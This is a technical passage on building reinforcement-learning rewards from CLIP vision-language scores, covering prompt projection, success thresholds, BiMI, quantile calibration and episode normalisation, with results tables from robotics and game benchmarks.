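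Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, compared α = 0 with α = 1 on five tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used the projected reward as a competitor to their own method, so they had no particular reason to tune it. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The researchers also measured how well each reward correlated with the simulator's true reward, and how often it picked the better of two short trajectory segments, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each cell gives the result at α = 0 and then at α = 1:

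| Task | Agent's success (%) | Correlation with true reward | Better segment picked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 60.3 → 64.3 | 0.15 → −0.08 | 62 → 41 |
| Close a door | 45.8 → 41.1 | −0.15 → −0.49 | 59 → 10 |
| Close a drawer | 69.4 → 73.5 | −0.14 → −0.03 | 65 → 58 |
| Close a faucet | 60.1 → 33.7 | −0.29 → 0.08 | 25 → 65 |
| Open a window | 23.9 → 23.7 | 0.41 → −0.33 | 88 → 16 |
| Average | 51.9 → 47.3 | −0.01 → −0.17 | 59.8 → 38.0 |

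The success rates are the least informative column. Agents succeeded about half the time with a reward uncorrelated with the true one, which suggests that much of their success came from the recorded trajectories. For the faucet, success fell sharply even though both measures of the reward improved.

In the last column, full projection picked the worse segment on the door nine times out of ten. A noisy reward would be right about half the time, so the direction from "door" to "close door" must have pointed the wrong way for these images. On the window, the projected reward was usually wrong even though the raw score was usually right. Full projection follows the contrast between the goal and baseline scores, so the baseline score must have risen more than the goal score as the task progressed. Projection removed the useful signal, which was in the part that the two prompts shared.

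The wording of the prompts may partly explain the poor result. The goal prompts were commands such as "close door" and "move window left", and the baselines were single nouns such as "door" and "window". Descriptions such as "a closed door" would have been a fairer test because they suit CLIP better than commands. The comparison also omitted the intermediate strengths that Rocamonde and colleagues recommend.

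*VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) tested whether the reward rose during successful runs, using videos of real robots and a baseline prompt that described the environment. The measure was a rank correlation between reward and time, which is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before and 0 if there is no relation. Across ten sets of videos, covering tasks such as folding cloth and stacking blocks, the correlation averaged 0.03 for the raw score and 0.01 for the projected reward. Projection did better on five sets and worse on the other five. On the worst of them, a long sweeping task, it lowered the correlation from −0.13 to −0.23.

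The encoder in that study was ViT-B/32, a small one of the kind that should benefit most from projection. But projection can recover almost nothing if the raw score contains almost no information about progress. Ziakas and Russo also trained a small network to predict progress from single frames, using embeddings from the same encoder, and it reached only 0.05 to 0.25. Networks that also remembered earlier frames reached 0.43 to 0.86. Much of what the reward lacked was therefore information from earlier frames, which projecting a single frame can't supply in any direction.

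### Text directions and image directions

Projection assumes that the change between two sentences points the same way in CLIP's space as the change between the matching images. Image-editing researchers made this assumption first. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) retrains an image generator to produce a new kind of picture that the user describes only in words. It subtracts the text embedding of the old kind from that of the new kind, then trains the generator so that each picture's embedding moves parallel to the difference.

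*StyleGAN-NADA* compares two pictures made from the same random input, before and after the retraining, so everything the pictures share cancels on the image side as well. This doesn't happen with a projected reward, which is computed from a single frame with no "before" picture.

Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025), in *AIR*, tested the assumption with eight CLIP-like models and six collections of images. They took pairs of categories, averaged the image embeddings in each category, and measured

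misalignment = 1 − cos(image change, text change)

which is 0 if the two changes are parallel and 1 if they are at right angles. Misalignment was clearly present, and it grew with the distance between the categories. From Scottish terrier to Bernese mountain dog it was 0.285, an angle of about 44 degrees. From grey wolf to Bernese mountain dog it was 0.576, or about 65 degrees.

For a reward, an angle of θ has two costs. If kneeling moves the image embedding by a distance m, the contrast changes by only

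m × ‖g − b‖ × cos θ

At 65 degrees, the projection keeps 42% of the movement. The rest of d points in directions unrelated to kneeling, so light or scenery that lies in those directions also affects the reward, even at α = 1.

The angle for a robot is hard to predict. Frames from one simulator are very similar, and the trend in *AIR* suggests that small changes are better aligned. But the categories in that study were kinds of object, which CLIP represents better than poses. The study also averaged over many images per category, while an agent receives rewards for individual frames. Someone with a few frames of success and failure can measure the angle directly by subtracting the average failure embedding from the average success embedding and comparing the result with d.

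A single direction is also the same for every starting point. *Improving Diversity in Zero-Shot GAN Adaptation with Semantic Variations* (2023) points out that the method in *StyleGAN-NADA* pushes every picture the same way. To kneel, a standing robot has to lower itself and a fallen robot has to get up, so their images need to change in different ways. With one fixed direction, the reward may track progress well from one starting point and badly from the other.

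### Choosing the baseline prompt

The baseline decides what the reward ignores. Rocamonde and colleagues define it as a description of the environment in its default state, whatever the goal. They used "a humanoid robot" for all eight humanoid tasks and did no prompt engineering. (The project page of Rocamonde and colleagues gives the baseline as "a humanoid", which would leave the difference between a humanoid and a robot inside d.)

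A baseline that shares most of its words with the goal makes the reward less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the image. If those changes are equally likely in every direction, the contrast picks up ‖g − b‖ times as much of them as the raw score does, or 0.45 times as much in the example. From standing to kneeling, both the raw score and the contrast rise by 0.035, so the contrast's signal-to-noise ratio is 2.2 times the raw score's. Moving the baseline closer to the goal in meaning can't improve this ratio indefinitely, because the signal shrinks too.

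The correction fails if the baseline is unrelated. "A bowl of fruit" scores the same on every frame, so the contrast is the raw score minus a constant, and D ranks above B again. Every frame contains a robot, so the direction from fruit to a kneeling robot mostly measures whether a robot is present.

A baseline that describes the starting pose, such as "a humanoid robot standing", gives a sharper contrast. If its similarity to the goal prompt were 0.85, full projection would spread the four frames over a range of 0.029 instead of 0.018. But it can also reward the agent for anything that doesn't look like standing. In the example, the lying robot scores 0.284 on the standing prompt, which keeps its contrast low. If it scored 0.262, like the half-crouched robot, its contrast would be 0.006, above the half-crouched robot's −0.010.

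Testing several baselines takes little compute because the image embeddings don't change. An experimenter can compute d·s on the labelled frames for each candidate, then keep the wording that separates successes from failures most clearly relative to the variation within each group. The frames should include failures that look nothing like the starting pose, or this test will favour baselines that reward falling over.

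### Goals that differ from the baseline in several ways

The prompt for one of the failed humanoid tasks was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed". It adds standing up and crossed arms to the baseline "a humanoid robot", and d mixes the two in proportions set by the text encoder. Suppose standing up raises the contrast by 0.020 and crossing the arms raises it by another 0.004. An agent that stands with its arms at its sides then gets 83% of the available gain, and small changes in how it stands can easily outweigh the effect of crossing its arms. Increasing α doesn't change these proportions.

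Using "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline would remove most of the standing component from d. The reward would then depend mainly on the arms, so the agent would need a separate reward for staying upright, such as the simulator's existing height-based reward. This would be easy to test on the tasks that failed, but it would not help if, as Rocamonde and colleagues suspect, the encoder can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing.

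Zhou and colleagues argue that goal-baseline regularisation isn't adaptable enough for complex tasks. Their method, MARVL, splits each task into stages and gives each stage its own text direction and image direction. The text direction might run from "robot arm" to "robot press button", while the image direction runs from a picture of the starting state to a picture of the stage's goal. MARVL shrinks the part of the text embedding at right angles to the text direction by the factor 1 − α, does the same to the image embedding using the image direction, and takes the cosine similarity of the two results as the reward.

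The image direction means that the method no longer relies on text to decide which visual changes to filter out. It doesn't remove the need for text and images to agree, however. The filter leaves the start and goal pictures themselves unchanged, so at α = 1 the total rise in reward from start to goal is

(goal image − start image)·d

where d is again the text direction. If the two directions are at right angles, the agent gains nothing by finishing the stage. The method also needs a goal picture for each stage. Zhou and colleagues collected theirs by hand, though they show that an image generator can supply them. On eight Meta-World tasks, MARVL agents did about as well as agents trained on the simulator's hand-written reward, but that comparison also includes the benefit of a fine-tuned encoder and a threshold on the reward.

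Other recent methods take the baseline from the agent's own images. Zhang and colleagues penalise similarity to the first frame of the episode. *Rewarding Change beyond State* compares the visual change over a few steps with a sentence describing the desired change, which is closer to the original use of text directions in *StyleGAN-NADA*.

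## Thresholding the score into success or failure

A goal such as kneeling is either met or not met, but the rewards discussed so far give partial credit for a half-crouch. A threshold removes this partial credit by giving the agent 1 if the score is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets no reward for hovering near the goal, but it also gets no signal that it is getting closer.

### The binary reward

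For any score computed from a frame, the thresholded reward is

r = 1 if score > β, otherwise 0

where β is the threshold. In the kneeling example, a threshold of 0.26 on the raw score accepts frame C (kneeling, 0.275) and wrongly accepts frame D (lying in bright light, 0.268). The EPIC distance from the success labels is then 0.46, worse than the 0.40 of the raw score. A threshold of 0.5 on the three-prompt softmax accepts only C, which brings the distance to 0.

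A raw threshold of 0.27 would also work on these four frames. But if every pose can occur in both kinds of light, the half-crouch can score as high as 0.273 and kneeling as low as 0.275, so a raw threshold would have to fit in a gap of 0.002. With the prompt contrast, the gap is 0.021 in either light.

Thresholding depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting them first makes no difference. With two prompts, the softmax probability exceeds β exactly when

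s·g − s·b > τ ln(β / (1 − β))

so the temperature and the threshold amount to a single setting. With matching thresholds, full projection gives the same rewards as the two-prompt softmax. Thresholding can't repair a wrong order, though. If a failure outscores a success, any threshold that accepts the success also accepts the failure.

Thresholding loses detail but gives the reward a fixed scale and a meaningful zero. An agent that hovers in a half-crouch receives nothing from a correct binary reward, whereas with raw scores it can receive far more than it would for kneeling. Crossing the threshold can also end the episode, so nobody has to write code that detects kneeling. An agent that triggers the reward after t steps then has a return of γᵗ, so its best policy is to trigger it as soon as possible.

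This strongly favors a wrongly accepted state if it is quick to reach. Suppose the threshold accepts frame D, and the robot needs 20 steps to kneel but only 5 to lie down under the lamp. At γ = 0.99, lying down has a discounted return of 0.95, and kneeling has 0.82.

Noise is also a problem when the episode ends at the first reward. Suppose the raw score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the threshold is 0.27. A standing robot with an average score of 0.240 crosses the threshold on 7% of frames, so it is almost certain to cross at least once in 100 independent frames. Averaging the score over 16 independent frames before applying the threshold reduces the standard deviation to 0.005. A standing robot then almost never passes, while a kneeling robot passes 84% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller because consecutive frames share much of their noise.

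### CLIP as a success detector in a house and on a phone

Baumli and colleagues trained their agents with a binary reward, which was 1 if the goal's softmax probability exceeded a threshold β. They computed this probability using a random but fixed set of other goals from the same environment as negatives. An episode ended when the agent received the CLIP reward or time ran out. The agents never received the true reward, and the researchers did not train CLIP further.

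One environment was Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, where the agent had to find an object, lift it, or pick it up and place it near another. The other environment was an emulated Android phone, which the agent operated by touching and swiping. In the easier set of tasks, it had to open one of ten common apps, such as Gmail or the calculator. The harder set added fifty less familiar apps.

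"Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards" tests how well the reward identifies success on a fixed collection of Playhouse trajectories, using different values of the threshold β. Each threshold gives a precision, the share of rewarded cases that are real successes, and a recall, the share of real successes that get a reward. Raising β usually improves precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall shows how good the underlying score is without fixing a threshold. Models with 1.4 billion parameters had better curves than models with 200 million, and agents trained on the larger models also earned more true reward. The curves are therefore useful for choosing a model before training any agents.

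A success detector's precision depends on how common successes are, so precision measured on one set of frames may not predict how often an agent's rewards will be wrong. For example, a detector that catches 90% of successes and accepts 1% of failures has a precision of 91% if one frame in ten shows a success. With an untrained agent that succeeds on one frame in a thousand, its precision is 8%, so most of the agent's early rewards are wrong.

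Prompt wording made a clear difference to the phone agents. With a binary reward, a phrase that slightly lowers the probability can push real successes below β, so the agent gets no reward for them.

An episode's total reward is at most 1, so the gap between the average CLIP reward and the average true reward gives a minimum rate of false positives. If CLIP gives a reward in 80% of episodes and the agent succeeds in 60%, at least 20% of episodes ended on a false positive. The published comparison measures the CLIP reward on training goals but the true reward on goals held out from training, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliar goals. Because the episode ends at the first reward, an agent can collect at most one false positive per episode. This may help explain why the researchers saw no sign of agents exploiting the reward within their training budget.

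### The case against false positives

A threshold has to trade false positives against false negatives, which are successes that get no reward. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm. Their agents followed a list of instructions, one after another, with a reward for fulfilling each. The argument has five steps:

1. A reward for fulfilling an instruction acts as an estimate of how close the agent is to the final goal. If the goal pays 1 and is k steps away, the current state is worth γᵏ.
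2. An agent that gets the reward without fulfilling the instruction will have to go back and do it. The goal is farther away than the reward implies, so the estimate is too high.
3. Training on such estimates introduces a bias, a loss that better learning can't remove. An earlier analysis limits this bias to a constant times the sum of two terms. One adds up the underestimates along the best policy's path, and the other adds up the overestimates along the agent's own path.
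4. The second term can't be positive if every estimate h(s) is pessimistic, meaning that h(s) ≤ max[r + γh(s′)], where the maximum is over the available actions and s′ is the next state. Low estimates then cost only what they add to the first term.
5. One overestimate can break this condition. Overestimated states also attract the agent, which puts more of them on its path and makes the second term grow.

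The last step doesn't fully separate the two kinds of error, because false negatives can also break the condition. Suppose the estimate at one state is a correct 0.9, but CLIP misses the successes in every state that can follow, so their estimates are 0. If there is no true reward on the way, the right-hand side of the condition is 0 and the condition fails. Only consistently low estimates are safe. The argument also relies on comparing upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean a higher loss.

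The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Huang and colleagues computed their artificial rewards from the game's internal state. One version removed the reward from x% of the subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The second version lowered the final score more, but it also contained more errors for the same x, because the map has far more places than there are subgoals.

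Another experiment gives clearer results. In it, the agent had to leave through a particular door in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some agents also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Learning speed is the area under the curve of reward during training, so higher values mean faster learning.

| Training signal | Learning speed | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | none succeeded | 0% |
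| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Bonus and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Bonus and a reward that also pays near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Bonus and a reward that ignores the order of instructions | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The researchers treat the bonus alone as the case in which every instruction reward is missing. Performance is then only slightly lower than with a perfect reward (0.550 instead of 0.608), while both kinds of false positive reduce it greatly. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, agents kept pursuing the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens the door.

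But the same table shows the opposite for agents without the bonus. A perfect instruction reward raised their success from 0% to 100%, so losing it entirely would return them to 0%. False negatives do little harm only when something else, such as the bonus, leads the agent to the goal.

Research on language models, which often learn from automatic checks of their answers, helps to explain when false positives matter most. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in these checks. If the errors are random, the average reward for an answer is

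false positive rate + J × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong)

where J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. Random errors thus add a constant and shrink the useful signal. In one experiment on writing code with J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a similarly small difference. Its best reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. The paper warns that such differences don't establish a general preference for one error over the other.

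Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. CLIP's false positives are often of this kind because they depend on things the agent can change, such as its position or what is in view. A strict threshold is therefore a sensible default for CLIP rewards, provided the agent has another way to find its first successes.

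### BiMI: a threshold with a deduction for frequent signals

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), has three parts. It sets a threshold q from the scores of known successes. It pays for each instruction only once and then moves on to the next, whereas the earlier methods kept paying until the agent had collected 2.0 for an instruction. Finally, it deducts an amount that depends on how often the signal fires:

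r = max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0)

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the share of time steps in the previous round of training on which the score for that instruction passed the threshold. If "climb down the ladder" passed on 30% of steps, the reward for passing drops from 1 to 0.7. Subtracting p lowers the reward for scores that pass often, because a score that passes whatever the agent does gives no information. The subtraction is a simplified form of a formula for mutual information, which measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about the instruction.

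MineCLIP's DIRECT reward has the same form, but it subtracts the fixed chance level 1/N, whereas BiMI estimates the chance level from the agent's behavior. The drawback of BiMI's approach is that this estimate, p, also rises as the agent gets better at the task. If a robot had learned to kneel for 80% of each episode, its reward for kneeling would drop to 0.2.

The researchers tested BiMI in three environments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent followed a list of 97 instructions. In Minigrid, a world of simple coloured shapes, it had to touch objects in the right order. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the instructions led towards mining a diamond. They had first fine-tuned CLIP on expert play from each game. The scores below are a geometric average of success rates over all subtasks, on scales that differ between environments, for a CLIP reward that uses only the latest frame:

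| Reward | *Montezuma* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus, no CLIP | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Thresholded, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Thresholded, with deduction (BiMI) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| CLIP similarity and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

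In Minigrid, the binary reward more than doubled the score, and the deduction raised it further. CLIP has the most trouble with Minigrid's abstract pictures, so there were many false positives to remove. Even so, BiMI with the exploration bonus scored only slightly higher than the bonus alone (57.7 versus 55.5).

The binary reward on its own didn't help in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Huang and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, since giving a reward less often doesn't help an agent find the next one. BiMI alone improved the score slightly, but combining it with the exploration bonus worked 53% better than the bonus alone. The agents also received far fewer rewards for falling off cliffs. These results are the paper's best evidence that a thresholded CLIP reward can add something useful.

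In Crafter, the deduction lowered the score from 10.7 to 8.0. Players must eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the deduction makes each repetition worth less. With a second CLIP reward, which used several recent frames, the score also fell, from 11.1 to 9.4. No CLIP reward matched the game reward alone. The researchers attributed this to the fixed list of instructions, which doesn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack.

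The comparison doesn't show which part of the binary reward caused its gains. The original reward was graded and given repeatedly, and the new one changed both properties at once. Testing a graded reward given only once per instruction would separate their effects.

### What the quantile guarantees

BiMI's threshold relies on a result from Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). The method scores a set of known successes and places the threshold so that only a small fraction α of them fall below it. A new success from the same source will then fall below it with a probability of at most α. With α = 10% and 19 kneeling frames, the threshold is the second-lowest score. With fewer than nine frames, the threshold must accept everything to guarantee 10%.

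This guarantee limits false negatives but not false positives, which Huang and colleagues consider worse. It would still hold if every failure also scored above the threshold. Sadinle and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind gives the fewest false positives possible for a given false negative rate, but only if the score is the true probability of success. CLIP similarity is not that probability, as the high score of the robot lying in bright light shows.

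The results in Minigrid illustrate the difference. On test data, the single-frame reward recognised 96% of successes, as promised, but only 70% of the cases it accepted were real. In Crafter, Huang and colleagues report precision and recall of 98%, and the agents still did badly. They explain that agents in training reach situations unlike those in the test data. (The Crafter figures also need some caution. The paper gives an F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, of 76%, when two values of 98% should give 98%.)

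The paper's pseudocode also sets the threshold too high, at roughly the 90th percentile of the success scores, which would reject about nine successes in ten. The reported recall of 95% or more suggests that the experiments used a threshold at the low end of those scores, as the guarantee requires. Anyone copying the pseudocode would need to check the percentile first.

The guarantee also requires new successes to resemble the ones used for calibration. If someone calibrates only on brightly lit kneeling frames, which score about 0.296, the threshold may reject every robot that kneels in normal light.

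### Setting a threshold without labelled successes

A new task may have no successful examples for calibrating the threshold. A softmax threshold of 0.5 doesn't require any, because a score above 0.5 means the goal prompt is more probable than all the other prompts combined. However, this threshold can still give the full reward to a frame that matches none of the prompts, such as one showing only the empty floor.

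Failures are much easier to collect than successes, because an untrained agent almost always fails. The argument behind the quantile guarantee also applies to failures, where it limits false positives, the more important error. If someone records 99 episodes of random behaviour and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them, a new random episode will cross it with a probability of at most 1%. Because this method compares only the highest score from each episode, it accounts for the many chances an episode has to cross the threshold and doesn't assume that frames are independent.

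This guarantee covers only random behaviour. Once the agent starts to learn, it reaches new states, and training pushes it towards those that cross the threshold. The threshold may also be so high that it rejects real successes. The procedure is therefore worth repeating during training, with a person checking a few of the accepted frames. Twenty such checks can reveal a common false positive, such as the lamp, without anyone labelling a full data set.

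### Moving a threshold to other prompts and scenes

A raw-score threshold chosen for one prompt is unlikely to suit another. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 real captions with altered versions for the same images. The median cosine was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. The gap is small partly because CLIP truncates long captions, and many of the alterations came after that point. But even in the quarter of pairs with the largest drops, some drops were as small as 0.008. If typical scores differ between images by more than that, a single threshold can't separate right from wrong captions across them.

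Softmax probabilities are easier to compare between scenes, but they depend on the list of prompts. In the earlier calculation, kneeling would pass a threshold of 0.5 with one negative prompt but fail with ten. The threshold therefore has to change whenever someone adds or removes negative prompts or changes the temperature.

Training a detector for the task doesn't remove the problem. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes a video classifier trained on ten expert demonstrations, with a threshold of 0.9 chosen using the same ten. Almost none of the agent's attempts passed at that threshold, so the researchers lowered it to 0.5. The classifier gave very high scores to the demonstrations it had been trained on, but successful attempts by a less skilled agent looked different.

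### Finding the first reward

An agent can't learn from a binary reward until it has triggered that reward. If random behaviour succeeds in one episode out of 1,000, the first success takes 1,000 episodes on average, and with a detector that misses half of all successes, the first detected success takes 2,000. A graded reward could lead the agent to success by rewarding intermediate poses, such as a half-crouch.

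One solution is to divide the task into stages, each with its own prompt and threshold. Huang and colleagues estimate the benefit by treating learning without rewards as a random walk through the possible settings of the policy network. The time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance, D². With n equal stages the total becomes

n × (D/n)² = D²/n

so ten stages cut the time to a tenth. Real learning algorithms don't wander quite so aimlessly, and the stages have to lie on a good route. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with only the exploration bonus found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope, and learned faster than agents that followed perfect instruction rewards by way of a ladder.

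Another solution is to add a graded reward for exploration and use the binary one to confirm success. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, did this for simulated and real robot arms. Before each episode, a video generator trained on three to five expert videos produces a video of success from the current starting position. The robot earns a graded reward for following this video. A separate encoder, trained for each task, compares the robot's frames with the last part of the video. If any frame reaches a cosine similarity of 0.95, GPT-5.5 judges from the closest frame whether the task is complete.

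The robot needed both rewards. It succeeded too rarely to learn efficiently without the graded reward, and without the success check it could earn a high reward by copying the expert's arm movements while failing to move the object. When the success reward had a weight of 1, the graded reward dominated and learning was slow or poor. A weight of 50 worked well on one task and badly on another, and the researchers settled on 10. A third option, which keeps more of the score's information, is to give a reward only when the score exceeds its previous best in the episode.

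The 0.95 threshold worked for all their tasks, but it can be more lenient than Baumli and colleagues' β. A failure that passes it triggers one unnecessary call to GPT-5.5 and earns no reward unless that model also makes a mistake. The accuracy of this second check depends heavily on which images the model receives. On a set of images of a robot closing a tap, it was right 100% of the time when it also received pictures of the starting and finished states, and 42% of the time without them.

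### Thresholds on a model's answer

Much recent work on success detection, like the GPT-5.5 check, uses a generative model's answer to a question instead of CLIP similarity. *WorldGym* (2025) gives GPT-4o a video of a robot and uses its yes-or-no answer. This requires no threshold, but the detector can't be made stricter. An earlier version that used only the first and last frames was much less accurate, which suggests that rewards based on single frames may be inaccurate too.

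Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, restored the threshold by using the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes":

r = 1 if P("yes") > 0.8, otherwise 0

The detector was a version of Qwen3-VL, a small open model, fine-tuned on labelled robot videos. On 40 videos labelled by a person, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures when it answered yes or no, a precision of 65%. A yes-or-no answer amounts to a threshold of about 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 greatly reduced the number of accepted failures, and is the same adjustment as raising β on a CLIP softmax.

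A strict threshold suited their purpose. They generated 500 artificial robot videos for each type of task, kept the ones that passed, and trained the robot's policy to imitate them. If the threshold rejected a successful video, they could easily generate another, but an accepted failure would have taught the robot a mistake. An agent still waiting for its first reward can't replace a missed success as easily. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 87% of trials, compared with 75% when it imitated only its real successes. This improvement reflects the artificial videos and the threshold together, because the researchers didn't train a policy without the threshold.

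Better models still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robot tasks. The model gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and two out of five to one that had successfully opened a drawer.

*TOPReward* (2026) uses almost the same probability as *VLAW* but without a threshold. It asks a model whether a video shows the completed task and uses the probability of the answer "True" as a graded reward. An agent can then learn from an increase in probability long before the probability is high enough to count as success. Without the threshold, however, the reward's scale and zero point again depend on the model, the prompt and the scene.

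## Normalising scores within an episode

A CLIP score of 0.26 may be high in one scene and low in another, and a fixed threshold can't adjust for that. An alternative is to judge each score against other scores from the same episode. Researchers do this in four ways, which are easy to confuse. Write x₀ for the score of the first frame and xₜ for the score at step t:

- First-frame subtraction: xₜ − x₀
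- Rescaling: (xₜ − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest scores of the whole episode
- Standardising: (xₜ − mean) / standard deviation, using the scores so far
- New-best reward: max(0, xₜ − best score so far)

Two short episodes show how much the choice matters. In the first, the robot stands (frame A), half-crouches (B) and kneels (C). In the second, it stands (A), lies down under the lamp (D) and gets up into a half-crouch (B). The returns are undiscounted.

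| Reward | A, B, C | Return | A, D, B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.240, 0.252, 0.275 | 0.767 | 0.240, 0.268, 0.252 | 0.760 |
| First frame subtracted | 0, 0.012, 0.035 | 0.047 | 0, 0.028, 0.012 | 0.040 |
| Rescaled | 0, 0.34, 1 | 1.34 | 0, 1, 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Standardised | 0, 1, 1.33 | 2.33 | 0, 1, −0.12 | 0.88 |
| New best | 0, 0.012, 0.023 | 0.035 | 0, 0.028, 0 | 0.028 |

Rescaling gives the failed episode the higher return.

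### Subtracting the first frame

ZeST, a method for giving a robot its goal as a picture or a sentence, subtracts embeddings instead of scores. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, compare the change in the image since the first frame, s − s₀, with the change that the user wants, which for a text goal is the direction g − b. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward by taking the plain dot product:

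r = (s − s₀)·(g − b)

Multiplying it out gives

r = (s·g − s·b) − (s₀·g − s₀·b)

which is the prompt contrast minus its value at the start. If the episode starts at frame A, the half-crouched robot gets 0.014, the kneeling robot 0.035 and the robot lying under the lamp 0.008. The half-crouch now beats lying down, but the prompt contrast alone achieves that. Subtracting the same number from every frame can't reorder the frames of an episode.

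Subtracting the first frame's score removes differences between episodes. Suppose a lamp raises the goal score by 0.006 more than the baseline score. If the lamp is on for the whole episode, the extra 0.006 is also in the first frame's score and cancels. If the robot walks under the lamp halfway through, the first frame's score doesn't include the extra 0.006, so it remains in the later scores.

A drawback is that the reward for a frame now depends on how the episode began. Kneeling earns 0.035 after a standing start but only 0.021 after a half-crouched one, so a critic needs the starting score to predict the return. Noise in the first frame also affects every later reward. If a flicker lowers that frame's contrast by 0.01, the later rewards are all 0.01 too high. The subtraction moves the zero point but doesn't stop the agent from hovering in a half-crouch when kneeling ends the episode.

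Cui and colleagues' preferred version for image goals scales both differences to length 1 and takes the cosine:

r = (contrast now − contrast at the start) / (‖s − s₀‖ × ‖g − b‖)

The length ‖g − b‖ is the same throughout, but ‖s − s₀‖ changes from frame to frame, so this version can change how the frames rank. Suppose half-crouching moves the image embedding by 0.10 and kneeling moves it by 0.25. Both frames then score 0.31, because the cosine depends only on the direction of the change, not its size. An agent would get no more reward for going beyond the half-crouch, or even beyond a slight bend of the knees that moves the embedding in the same direction. On the other hand, irrelevant changes now lower the score. If lying down under the lamp moves the embedding by 0.40, frame D scores only 0.04. The first frame has no score because ‖s − s₀‖ is 0.

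### What ZeST and LAMP found

Cui and colleagues tested whether the cosine version could find images of a completed task. They recorded a simulated robot arm in a kitchen as it opened doors and turned knobs, with some attempts failing. For each goal, they took the 25 frames with the highest scores and counted how many really showed the goal. These are the averages for CLIP:

| Form of the goal | Recordings of one task | Recordings of all tasks |
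|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Pictures from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Sentences | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Sentences scored 9.8% in the first column, slightly worse than the 11.4% that random choice would have scored. Most of that 9.8% came from a single door, where sentences reached 46%. The paper's headline result, a 14-fold improvement over chance, came from internet pictures.

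The same encoder and subtraction worked well with picture goals, so the weak point is probably the match between a change in text and a change in images. Cosine similarity may also have been a poor choice for text goals, since straight-line distance between the two differences suited them better in a separate measurement.

CLIP also performed poorly on hand-held videos of people opening things, even when the goal was given as an image. When the recordings showed only one kind of object, 47% of its choices were right, compared with about 90% for two image encoders trained without text. The camera moves, so the viewpoint changes after the first frame, but this was also true for the other two encoders.

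The researchers then used the scores as rewards for learning from recorded kitchen trajectories, with internet pictures as the goals. The resulting policy reached 90.8% of expert performance, compared with 80.7% for one that copied the recorded actions. The two policies also used different learning algorithms, and the experiment included no text goals, so it provides little evidence about a reward based on a prompt.

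Adeniji and colleagues did use text. For the baseline b, they used a negative prompt describing the opposite action, such as "close microwave" for the goal "open microwave". They found that the ZeST reward was very noisy and did not rise smoothly over an expert's successful episode. They decided that such rewards were too unreliable to teach a task and used them only for pretraining, in a method called LAMP. The agent first practised with many different instructions in scenes full of random objects, then learned one task from a hand-written reward.

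Their main reward came from R3M, a model trained on video that also uses the first frame but has learned how to compare it with the current one. On the task of picking up a cup, agents pretrained with the R3M reward did consistently well, and those pretrained with the ZeST reward did reasonably well.

This is weak evidence that the ZeST reward tracks progress. During pretraining, 90% of the weight was on a bonus for exploring and only 10% on the language reward. In another comparison, which left out the exploration bonus, the researchers replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare, and the agents did about as well as with sensible instructions. Pretraining can evidently help even when the reward has nothing to do with the task. (With the bonus, the Shakespeare agents did much worse.)

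### Rescaling an episode to run from 0 to 1

Rescaling uses the full range from 0 to 1, but it gives the best frame of every episode a reward of 1, however bad that frame is. In the failed example episode, that frame shows the robot lying on the floor. Rescaling the prompt contrast instead doesn't help. The half-crouch then gets the 1 in the failed episode, which still has the higher return, 1.57 against 1.40.

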